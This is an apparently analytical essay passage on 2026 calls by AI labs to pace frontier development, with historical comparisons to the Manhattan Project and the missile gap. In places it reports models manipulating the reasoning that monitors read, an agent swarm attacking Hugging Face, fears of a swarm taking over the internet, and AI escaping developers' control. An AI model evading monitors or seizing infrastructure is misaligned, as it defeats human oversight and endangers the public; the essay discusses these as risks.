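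The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, put the number of signatures at 1,224 a day later. Amodei signed, as did several of Anthropic's co-founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Altman and Hassabis are not among the leading signatories Mowshowitz lists, and he found SpaceX's AI business conspicuously missing. He quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google. In a first-day copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list, 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous, so some may have worried about how colleagues or employers would react.

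Mowshowitz thinks the wording was deliberately vague so that people could sign whether or not they thought a slowdown was needed soon. A signature therefore shows only that someone wants the option to slow down. Nate Soares thought the wording was far too soft. He said that if some experts gave a bridge a 2 to 20 percent chance of collapsing and others gave it a 90 percent chance, the authorities would close it immediately.

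The statement was also less independent of the companies than a staff petition usually is. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped shape its language and that he had discussed the "need" to slow development with White House officials. OpenAI was cautious about timing in its endorsement, referring to pacing "at some point in the future".

Axios called the situation a "classic prisoner's dilemma" because everyone might be safer going slowly, but any company that slowed alone risked defeat. The same is true of an assurance game. The two games differ in what a company would do if all its rivals had already slowed down, which nobody had yet been able to observe.

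### Two essays in September

The lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged frontier companies to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing, in a letter of 4 September published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They asked the companies to do this themselves, whereas the employees had asked the government for help.

Two days later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), described the competitive pressure on the company in his essay *An Alien Mind*. He wrote that OpenAI directs its research towards AI that improves itself because it sees no other way to remain at the frontier, but that he did not necessarily think greatly accelerating this research was the right thing for researchers to do collectively. Competitors in the race models face the same conflict between keeping up and doing what is best collectively.

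Pachocki did not sound overconfident about OpenAI's safeguards. He reported that the company's main way of checking its models, reading the reasoning they write out as they work, was becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, are getting better at manipulating it, and can do more without writing anything down. He concluded that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer".

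He said that OpenAI would hold off on further scaling on its own if necessary, and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had shared safety standards. He thought the best argument for training much smarter models quickly was that people will need them as a defence against other AIs. That argument would still apply if OpenAI did not care about winning, but it depends on other developers continuing to build dangerous systems.

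On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called on companies to start pacing their development. Puel reports that Amodei had changed his mind because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of agents could do. Amodei feared that such a swarm could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months.

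Both developments raised Amodei's estimate of the danger, but neither gave him a new reason to trust China or his competitors. His change of mind is roughly what the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues predicts, since in that model a prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game when the harm from a disaster rises enough. The change also suggests that he was too certain in January, when he thought slowing down was impossible.

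Amodei promised that progress would "still seem fast". According to Puel, he was the first laboratory head to commit his laboratory to measures to slow down without waiting for others, but the measures were modest. Trent (2026) notes in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk all agreed with the essay within hours. None of them had to say how much they would slow down.

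### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Amodei, Musk for xAI, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that each company training frontier models should have:

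1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems are fixed.

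The companies also agreed to stop their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways, and to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The Accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves, though the Accord's text leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law later.

None of the reported terms limits how fast a company can develop AI, how much computing power it can use or how capable its next model can be. A company could double its pace and still comply, as long as it had working controls and people to check them. The Accord also sets no minimum for spending on safety.

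Still, the third layer could help with a later agreement on speed, because someone would have to check inside the companies that they were keeping to it. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, responded more as if nothing further were needed, saying that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

In July, employees of AI companies asked the government to help create a way to slow AI development. Two months later, the president told the companies to look after safety themselves. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 55 percent of respondents also said it would be good to slow AI development.

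### Releases, lobbying and dissent

OpenAI held its annual developer conference on the day of the Accord and announced products intended to make AI more capable and independent. Meta introduced its most capable models on 12 October. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, less than two months after Amodei's essay, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 November.

Epoch AI combines many tests of AI into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, beating GPT-6 Astra's previous record by 5 points, or a little over four months of progress at the usual rate. Epoch AI found that this score put the frontier ahead of the earlier trend. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Claude Fable 5.2.

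Frontier AI development did not visibly slow in the two months after Amodei's essay. That does not prove he was insincere, since Anthropic had probably done much of the work on Fable 5.2 before he wrote the essay. Models that companies began after September would be a fairer test. The first sign of a change at Anthropic was the training delay it announced on 30 November.

The record on lobbying is mixed. Amodei has asked for binding rules, but in October Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under the draft, The Next Web reported, the government could have blocked a model only by persuading a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, although Anthropic said it would rewrite that part. Brockman and his wife together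 gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. We do not know what they hoped to get in return.

Safety spending is harder to check. Amodei wrote that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and informing people about risks. That could mean 10 percent or 40 percent, depending on what Anthropic counts as safety. OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in new private funding, and Altman said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

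Some staff thought their employers were not doing enough. Jacob Coxon signed the July statement as an Anthropic employee. He resigned in September, a few days before Amodei's essay, and accused both Anthropic and his former employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives", as The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reports.

In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information. The three told the Associated Press that they disputed this, and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. OpenAI said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers also feared that communications about the case had discouraged open disagreement. Less open disagreement would make it harder for a company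 to correct its own overconfidence.

### Four explanations

Observers disagree about why the companies asked for a slowdown. There are at least four explanations, each leading to a different prediction.

| Why companies asked for a slowdown | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| They would slow down if they could trust their rivals to do so | They let outsiders inspect them, and slow down further when rivals do |
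| The leaders want to protect their position | They propose rules that hurt newcomers and followers most, and followers object |
| Warnings about AI are good publicity | They speak up when they need attention or money, and do nothing costly |
| They want the government to bear the cost | They ask the government to build and enforce the system, and wait until it does |

The first explanation is that the companies meant what they said. In its favour, in October Anthropic gave six people from the evaluator METR access similar to an employee's, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. But none of the pauses so far looks like a response to a rival's pause. OpenAI stopped because of problems with its own systems, and Anthropic delayed its next model because of concerns about that model's safety and security.

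Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) points out that Amodei called for a slowdown while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Trent says that "frontier" works like a moat, a business term for something that keeps competitors out. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted a similar criticism, that the company was trying to lock in its dominance.

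Musk's agreement with Amodei is weak evidence that the leaders wanted more than to protect their position. If that were all they wanted, we would expect companies that are behind to object, and Musk agreed even though he admitted in November that his own next model was not as good as one of Anthropic's. But agreeing required little of him, and a follower has a selfish reason to want the leader to slow down.

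The details of a speed limit would be more informative. If the leader scores 174 on Epoch AI's index and a follower scores 160, a limit of 7 points a year for both would preserve the leader's 14-point advantage indefinitely. If the limit applied only to the most capable model and the follower continued at 14 points a year, the follower would catch up in two years. A leader that proposed the second kind of limit would be giving up its lead. The draft bill doesn't fit this explanation well either, because a company that wanted regulation to keep out competitors would probably have asked for stricter rules.

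The main evidence for the publicity explanation is timing. Anthropic issued its September warnings while preparing to sell shares, and it warned investors in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose such risks, so the prospectus would probably include that warning whether or not it was good advertising. If the companies only wanted publicity, they would also be unlikely to follow their warnings with anything expensive. The pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic are evidence against the explanation because expensive chips may sit idle while training stops, although a few weeks' delay is a small expense for companies worth over a trillion dollars.

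The companies' requests support the fourth explanation better than the others. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work "led by the U.S. government". Government leadership benefits executives because it shifts the blame. If Amodei slows Anthropic down and the company falls behind, investors will blame him, but if a law slows every company down, they will blame the government. Yet a sincere executive would ask for the same thing, because only a government can negotiate with China or make every company comply, and companies that agree among themselves to delay products may violate antitrust law.

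This explanation also predicts that companies will do little until the government acts. After Trump told them to police themselves, they brought in evaluators and Anthropic delayed a model, but these steps were small compared with the slowdown Amodei had described. I would expect companies to do more if they were convinced that a swarm could take over the internet within a year, unless they also thought that acting alone was useless.

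These motives can coexist. An executive might sincerely fear AI, want rivals to slow down, welcome the publicity and hope that someone else bears the burden. The available facts count against the view that the warnings were only publicity, but they are not enough to distinguish a sincere wish to cooperate from a leading company's wish to stay ahead.

### Could one company slow down alone?

Some critics think the companies exaggerate how much they depend on one another. Mowshowitz argued in July that every major laboratory was spending far too little on alignment and safety, and that shifting resources there would benefit the company itself. He expected the shift to increase sales and thought it would be fine if it slowed capabilities a little. If he is right, the companies are making a mistake that has little to do with rivalry, and they can correct it without an agreement.

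The events of 2026 partly support him. OpenAI paused twice and was still roughly level with Anthropic at the top of Epoch AI's index in November. At the usual rate of 14 points a year, a six-week delay sets a company back about 1.6 points, a third of what Anthropic gained from a single release. So it is hard to believe that no company can pause briefly without falling too far behind.

A six-month pause, by contrast, would set a company back about 7 points, more than the difference between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Even if American companies all paused together, they could lose their lead to Chinese developers who kept up their pace. The researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in December that the best model with freely downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

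Whether a lone slowdown would make the world safer is a separate question from whether the company could survive it. In Gan's model, one laboratory that slows down achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would, but that is still a benefit. The staff who signed the July statement were asking only for tools that would take time to build, and in the meantime their employers could take short pauses that they could sustain.

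### What rivals would have to check

Companies that agreed to slow down would first need a way to measure how fast they were progressing. Computing power is an obvious measure because chips and data centres are hard to hide, but it doesn't capture improvements in algorithms. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

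If companies had agreed to train no model with more than 10²⁶ operations, Anthropic could still have released most of those models. The limit would also weaken over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, so achieving the same result would take about a sixth of the computing power a year later. Kaplan called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so limits on it could still slow the search for better algorithms. But an agreement would also need to include measurements of what models can do.

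Capability tests may reveal cheating too late. Suppose companies agreed to halve their pace, from 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index to 7. Over three months, an honest company would gain 1.75 points, and one that secretly kept its old pace would gain 3.5. If scores could be wrong by 2 points either way, the tests couldn't reliably distinguish the two. After a year, the 7-point difference would be much easier to detect, but the cheating company might already have a valuable lead. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, pacing lasts only if companies discover cheating within four months.

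Companies normally want their models to score high on capability tests, but a limit on the pace of AI development would give them a reason to want low scores. An evaluator who relied on a company's own results might therefore underestimate what a model can do. A company could also use its strongest model for internal research without releasing it, so tests of released products would come too late.

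Amodei seems to have had this in mind in his second essay, in November. His principles for legislation include evaluators with employee-like access and a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, does not require measuring speed. A developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would pause certain work and notify the others, which would pause related work too. They would resume only after putting precautions in place and meeting safety thresholds. The scheme needs a clear definition of failure, and it gives companies a reason not to look too hard for dangers, because finding one would stop their own work. In the fully voluntary version, only public pressure would keep other developers from continuing.

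Outside evaluators could reduce that temptation if they ran the tests themselves and could publish their findings. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI can also redact confidential information and may ask its assessors to delay publication. A delay of a few weeks would matter little in a yearly review of safety practices, but in a pacing agreement it would give a company that was cheating more time.

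METR has arrangements with both companies, so it could in principle tell each whether the other was keeping its word without revealing either's secrets. An agreement would need similar arrangements at Google, Meta and SpaceX, and eventually at Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. Otherwise the companies that had allowed outside access would still have to guess what the rest were doing.

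## Two weapons races as historical evidence

AI companies that cannot see their rivals' internal work have to guess how fast those rivals are moving. American officials had the same problem with Germany's atomic research in the Second World War and with Soviet missiles in the late 1950s. Historians can now compare the officials' guesses with what each country was building.

In *Are you really in a race?*, Haydn Belfield (2022) treats these two episodes as a warning. He argues that both times, able, well-meaning people wrongly became convinced that they were racing a totalitarian enemy and rushed to build a dangerous technology.

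### The German bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, began largely out of fear that Germany would build one first. *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015) finds that this fear peaked in mid-1942. That June, Arthur Compton, who led the project's Chicago laboratory, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones were due. Compton had no intelligence about German work and assumed that German physicists were as capable and determined as his own. His fear seems to have been sincere, but it also supported his request for a faster programme.

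Germany was turning away from the bomb at about the same time. In December 1941, with the war in Russia going badly, German researchers received an order to stop any work that would not produce results in time to help the war effort. The army then gave up the uranium project, and by June 1942 the munitions minister, Albert Speer, had concluded that trying to build a bomb was futile. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) cites an estimate that Germany spent 10 million marks on nuclear research during the war, compared with 2 billion on the V-2 rocket. Popp and colleagues think Germany might have managed a few plutonium bombs if it had started a major effort by mid-1940, but it never started one. The historian Mark Walker agrees that there was no industrial programme, but thinks the scientists did as much as they could with what they had,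 which Popp and colleagues dispute.

The Germans misjudged their rivals too, by underestimating them. They had decided that a bomb would take an immense effort, and thought it extremely unlikely that the Americans or anyone else would succeed. Each side assumed that the other saw the problem as it did, which is also why the Americans overestimated the Germans.

### What the Allies knew, and when

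By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress toward a bomb. The British could easily account for the movements of Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading physicist, and saw no sign of the factories a bomb would need. In January 1944, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed that a German weapon was unlikely but replied that "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion".

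Official language changed over the following months. In February, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told members of Congress that "we are probably in a race with the enemy", but by June he was describing the race in the past tense. In November, the scientific head of the mission that searched captured German laboratories concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one soon. The Allies became certain of this only in the spring of 1945.

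There were also public clues. Popp and colleagues point out that German journals published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by people whom a bomb project would have needed. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist in Britain, read the journals early in the war and found them reassuring. In March 1944, Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, noticed that a new German paper seemed to show ignorance of a decisive point, but he warned that this might be a deception.

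The project did not slow down as fear of a German bomb faded. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos for that reason, in late 1944, and Belfield cites an account that officials threatened to deport him if he revealed why. By then the project had enormous momentum, and the United States was still at war with Japan. Wellerstein adds that the remaining uncertainty was convenient for Groves, who could use the possibility of a German bomb to justify almost anything.

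Fear of a rival explains the start of the Manhattan Project much better than its last year. If fear of Germany had been the only motive, better information about the German bomb program should have slowed the work in 1944.

### Could the first test ignite the atmosphere?

In July 1942, Oppenheimer gathered a group of physicists at Berkeley. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) names eight others at the meeting, including Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski. Teller asked whether an atomic bomb could heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei. If that fusion released enough energy to fuse more nuclei, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

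Oppenheimer took the question seriously enough to travel by train to see Compton. Compton later recalled that they had agreed experiments would be needed to rule out the danger (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). Meanwhile, Bethe did a calculation and found the reaction extremely unlikely. In a 1991 interview, published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he said this soon convinced both Teller and Oppenheimer. Konopinski later studied the problem in more detail at Los Alamos.

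The calculation compares how fast fusion heats the air with how fast the air loses energy, because the reaction can spread only if the heating is faster. Very hot air loses energy quickly because its electrons give off X-rays, which escape through the surrounding atmosphere. In 1946, a year after the first test, Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a secret report. They did not know how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed a high rate, and the losses were still always greater than the gains. They called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor". They still wanted more research, because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

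Nobody had measured the relevant fusion rates before the Trinity test, the first explosion of an atomic bomb, on 16 July 1945. Wiescher and Langanke write that ignition therefore "could not be deemed impossible" at the time. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the rates and found that fusion was even less likely than the 1946 report had assumed.

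Bethe told Horgan that he had been completely certain before Trinity that the atmosphere would not ignite. He worried instead that a part he had helped design would fail and the bomb would fizzle. He also said that Enrico Fermi was joking when he offered bets on whether the atmosphere would ignite. This is one man's recollection 46 years later, and not everyone at the test was as confident. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, briefly thought when he saw the flash that the atmosphere had ignited.

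Accounts of this episode often cite a one-in-three-million chance of disaster. The figure comes from a 1959 article in which the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton had approved the test after calculating that the odds were slightly lower than that. Bethe replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had been no chance of disaster. The figure is therefore poor evidence of what the scientists believed in 1945.

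The physicists investigated the danger of igniting the atmosphere as soon as someone raised it, three years before the Trinity test, though the story is sometimes told as a reckless gamble. Their review was weak because only a few people checked the argument, in secret, and most of them wanted the project to succeed. They could be only as confident of safety as they were of the argument. If there was a 1 in 10,000 chance that it contained a serious mistake, and a 1 in 100 chance of ignition if it did, the risk was one in a million even if the calculation gave zero. It is also hard to blame the lack of experiments on the race with Germany, which had surrendered two months before the test.

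Belfield suggests that the same worry helped dissuade Germany from building the bomb, because Heisenberg could not rule out that fission would ignite the atmosphere. Speer remembered that Hitler disliked the idea of turning the earth into "a glowing star". But Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* attributes the German decision largely to logistics, and the shortage of time and resources is enough to explain it.

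### The missile gap

In August 1957, the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, and in October it launched Sputnik. The United States did not have a fully successful ICBM test until November 1958, so the Soviet lead in testing was real.

The "missile gap" was the fear that the Soviets would also have far more missiles ready to fire. On 7 November 1957, a panel of advisers gave President Eisenhower a secret report, *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age*, usually called the Gaither Report after the panel's chairman. It warned that American bombers might be "almost completely vulnerable" to Soviet missiles by 1959 and called the next two years critical. The panel had begun by studying fallout shelters and other civil defences, and more than ninety people contributed, according to the State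 Department's *Editorial Note*.

A month later, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. They lowered their forecasts over the next two years, but the forecasts remained far too high. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975) compares the February 1960 estimate with the number of launchers that later analysis found.

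| Date | Actual launchers | Agencies' estimate | Air Force estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The estimate for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high. The analysts knew that the Soviets had a working missile and could afford to build many more, and they thought a large force would be valuable to the Soviet Union. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted of mass production, and in June 1959 CIA analysts accepted his claim as fact. But Soviet leaders seem to have decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their bulky first missiles while they developed a smaller one.

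In August 1959, a panel of experts that had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet missile tests since its last meeting learned of only 15, and concluded that the programme was not a crash effort. But American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. According to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), analysts reasoned that a lack of firm evidence of missile sites did not mean there were none. Groves had reasoned the same way about Germany's atomic bomb programme.

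The analysts were less certain than their range of 140 to 200 suggests, although the range looks like a clear case of overprecision when the true number was 4. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimates, wrote in an unpublished note in February 1961 that the evidence on deployment was so fragmentary that he would have preferred to give no numbers. His office gave them because the threat was so important and defence planners needed figures.

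Institutional interests may have mattered too. The Air Force, which operated America's own long-range missiles, often gave the highest estimates, while the Army's dissents were often low. When the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers in *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), the Air Force still thought there were about 50.

#### How Ellsberg learned the truth

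Daniel Ellsberg worked on nuclear strategy at RAND in the late 1950s and believed he was helping to prevent a Soviet surprise attack. He worked seventy-hour weeks in his first summer there. He did not join RAND's generous pension plan because he doubted he would live to collect it.

In 1961, he learned that the gap did not exist. In his memoir, which Belfield quotes, he recalls an estimate of "exactly four" Soviet ICBMs, compared with about forty American ones. That Soviet figure is closer to the number analysts eventually settled on than to the September estimate of 10 to 25. Belfield dates the discovery to a June estimate, but the September document presents the sharp cut in the Soviet missile count as new.

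The number also made Ellsberg doubt his beliefs about Soviet aims. The Soviets could have built many more missiles in the years since their first test, when a surprise attack might have worked, but they had chosen not to. He concluded that he and his colleagues had been working "on a wrong problem" and had made the world less safe. The government kept the new estimate secret, so few people could learn this at the time. The American build-up continued, as the Manhattan Project had.

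### How far does Belfield's lesson go?

Belfield mainly advises finding out whether a rival is really racing before joining a race. He also warns that secrecy can keep a false belief from being corrected, and that scientists should remember that such projects depend on them. The mistake he describes is roughly the opposite of overplacement, since the Americans overestimated their rivals rather than themselves. Overestimating a rival could still reduce caution, just as a leader in the Armstrong model gives up safety needlessly if it underestimates its lead.

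However, he chose both cases because the belief was false, so we cannot infer from them how often people overestimate their rivals. He accepted this when readers raised it, and said he had meant to offer a cautionary tale. He also mentions the opposite mistake. American officials expected the Soviet Union to need about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it tested one in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

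The Soviet programmes that followed were real. Soviet physicists proposed a hydrogen bomb in December 1945, according to *The first dozen years of the history of ITEP Theoretical Physics Laboratory* (2012). An American estimate published by the State Department put the Soviet ICBM force at 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964. People who feared a missile gap were badly wrong about its size and timing, but the Soviet Union did eventually build a large force.

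American haste may have helped create its Soviet rival. Belfield thinks the Soviets built their first bomb quickly because they spied on the Manhattan Project, and according to the history of the ITEP laboratory, the idea for the hydrogen bomb probably came from intelligence too. Belfield also thinks nuclear weapons may have arrived a decade earlier because of the Manhattan Project, and ICBMs about five years earlier because of the missile gap. Both figures are guesses about what would have happened otherwise.

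Haste can also be sensible when nobody knows what a rival is doing. Suppose that facing a German bomb without one of their own would have meant a loss of 100 for the Allies, and that building one cost 5. If there was a 20 percent chance of a German bomb, the project was worth 20 as protection, well above its cost. If the chance had fallen to 2 percent by 1944, that protection was worth only 2, which would not alone have justified spending another 3 to finish the project. Belfield agrees that the scientists were "arguably right, ex ante" to begin. His argument is therefore stronger against continuing the project after the evidence changed than against starting it, although officials in 1944 also wanted the bomb for use against Japan.

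### Differences from AI

Governments ran both weapons programmes and were the only customers, so proof that there was no rival could have removed much of the reason to hurry. AI companies sell products to the public. If an AI company learned that its closest rival had given up, it would still have investors to repay and other competitors to beat.

AI companies also know much more about one another than the superpowers did. Anyone can test a rival's model on the day it comes out, and public benchmarks compare the leading models. An error as large as the missile gap would be hard to sustain about a released model but easier to make about a secret one. American intelligence detected almost all successful Soviet test launches and still misjudged how many missiles were deployed. Similarly, AI developers can know how good a rival's public model is without knowing what the rival has built internally,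 or whether it would slow down if they slowed down.

The danger also arises earlier with AI than with nuclear missiles. Missiles are most dangerous when someone fires them, and a country that builds too many in response to a false alarm can leave them unused. An AI system could cause a disaster while its developer is still testing it, as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face suggests, so skipping precautions because of a false alarm could do harm before any rival appears. The question about igniting the atmosphere is closer to AI, because the feared disaster could have happened during a test. But the physicists could base their calculations on well-understood laws and make pessimistic assumptions about what they did not know. AI developers have no comparable way to calculate when a system would escape their control.
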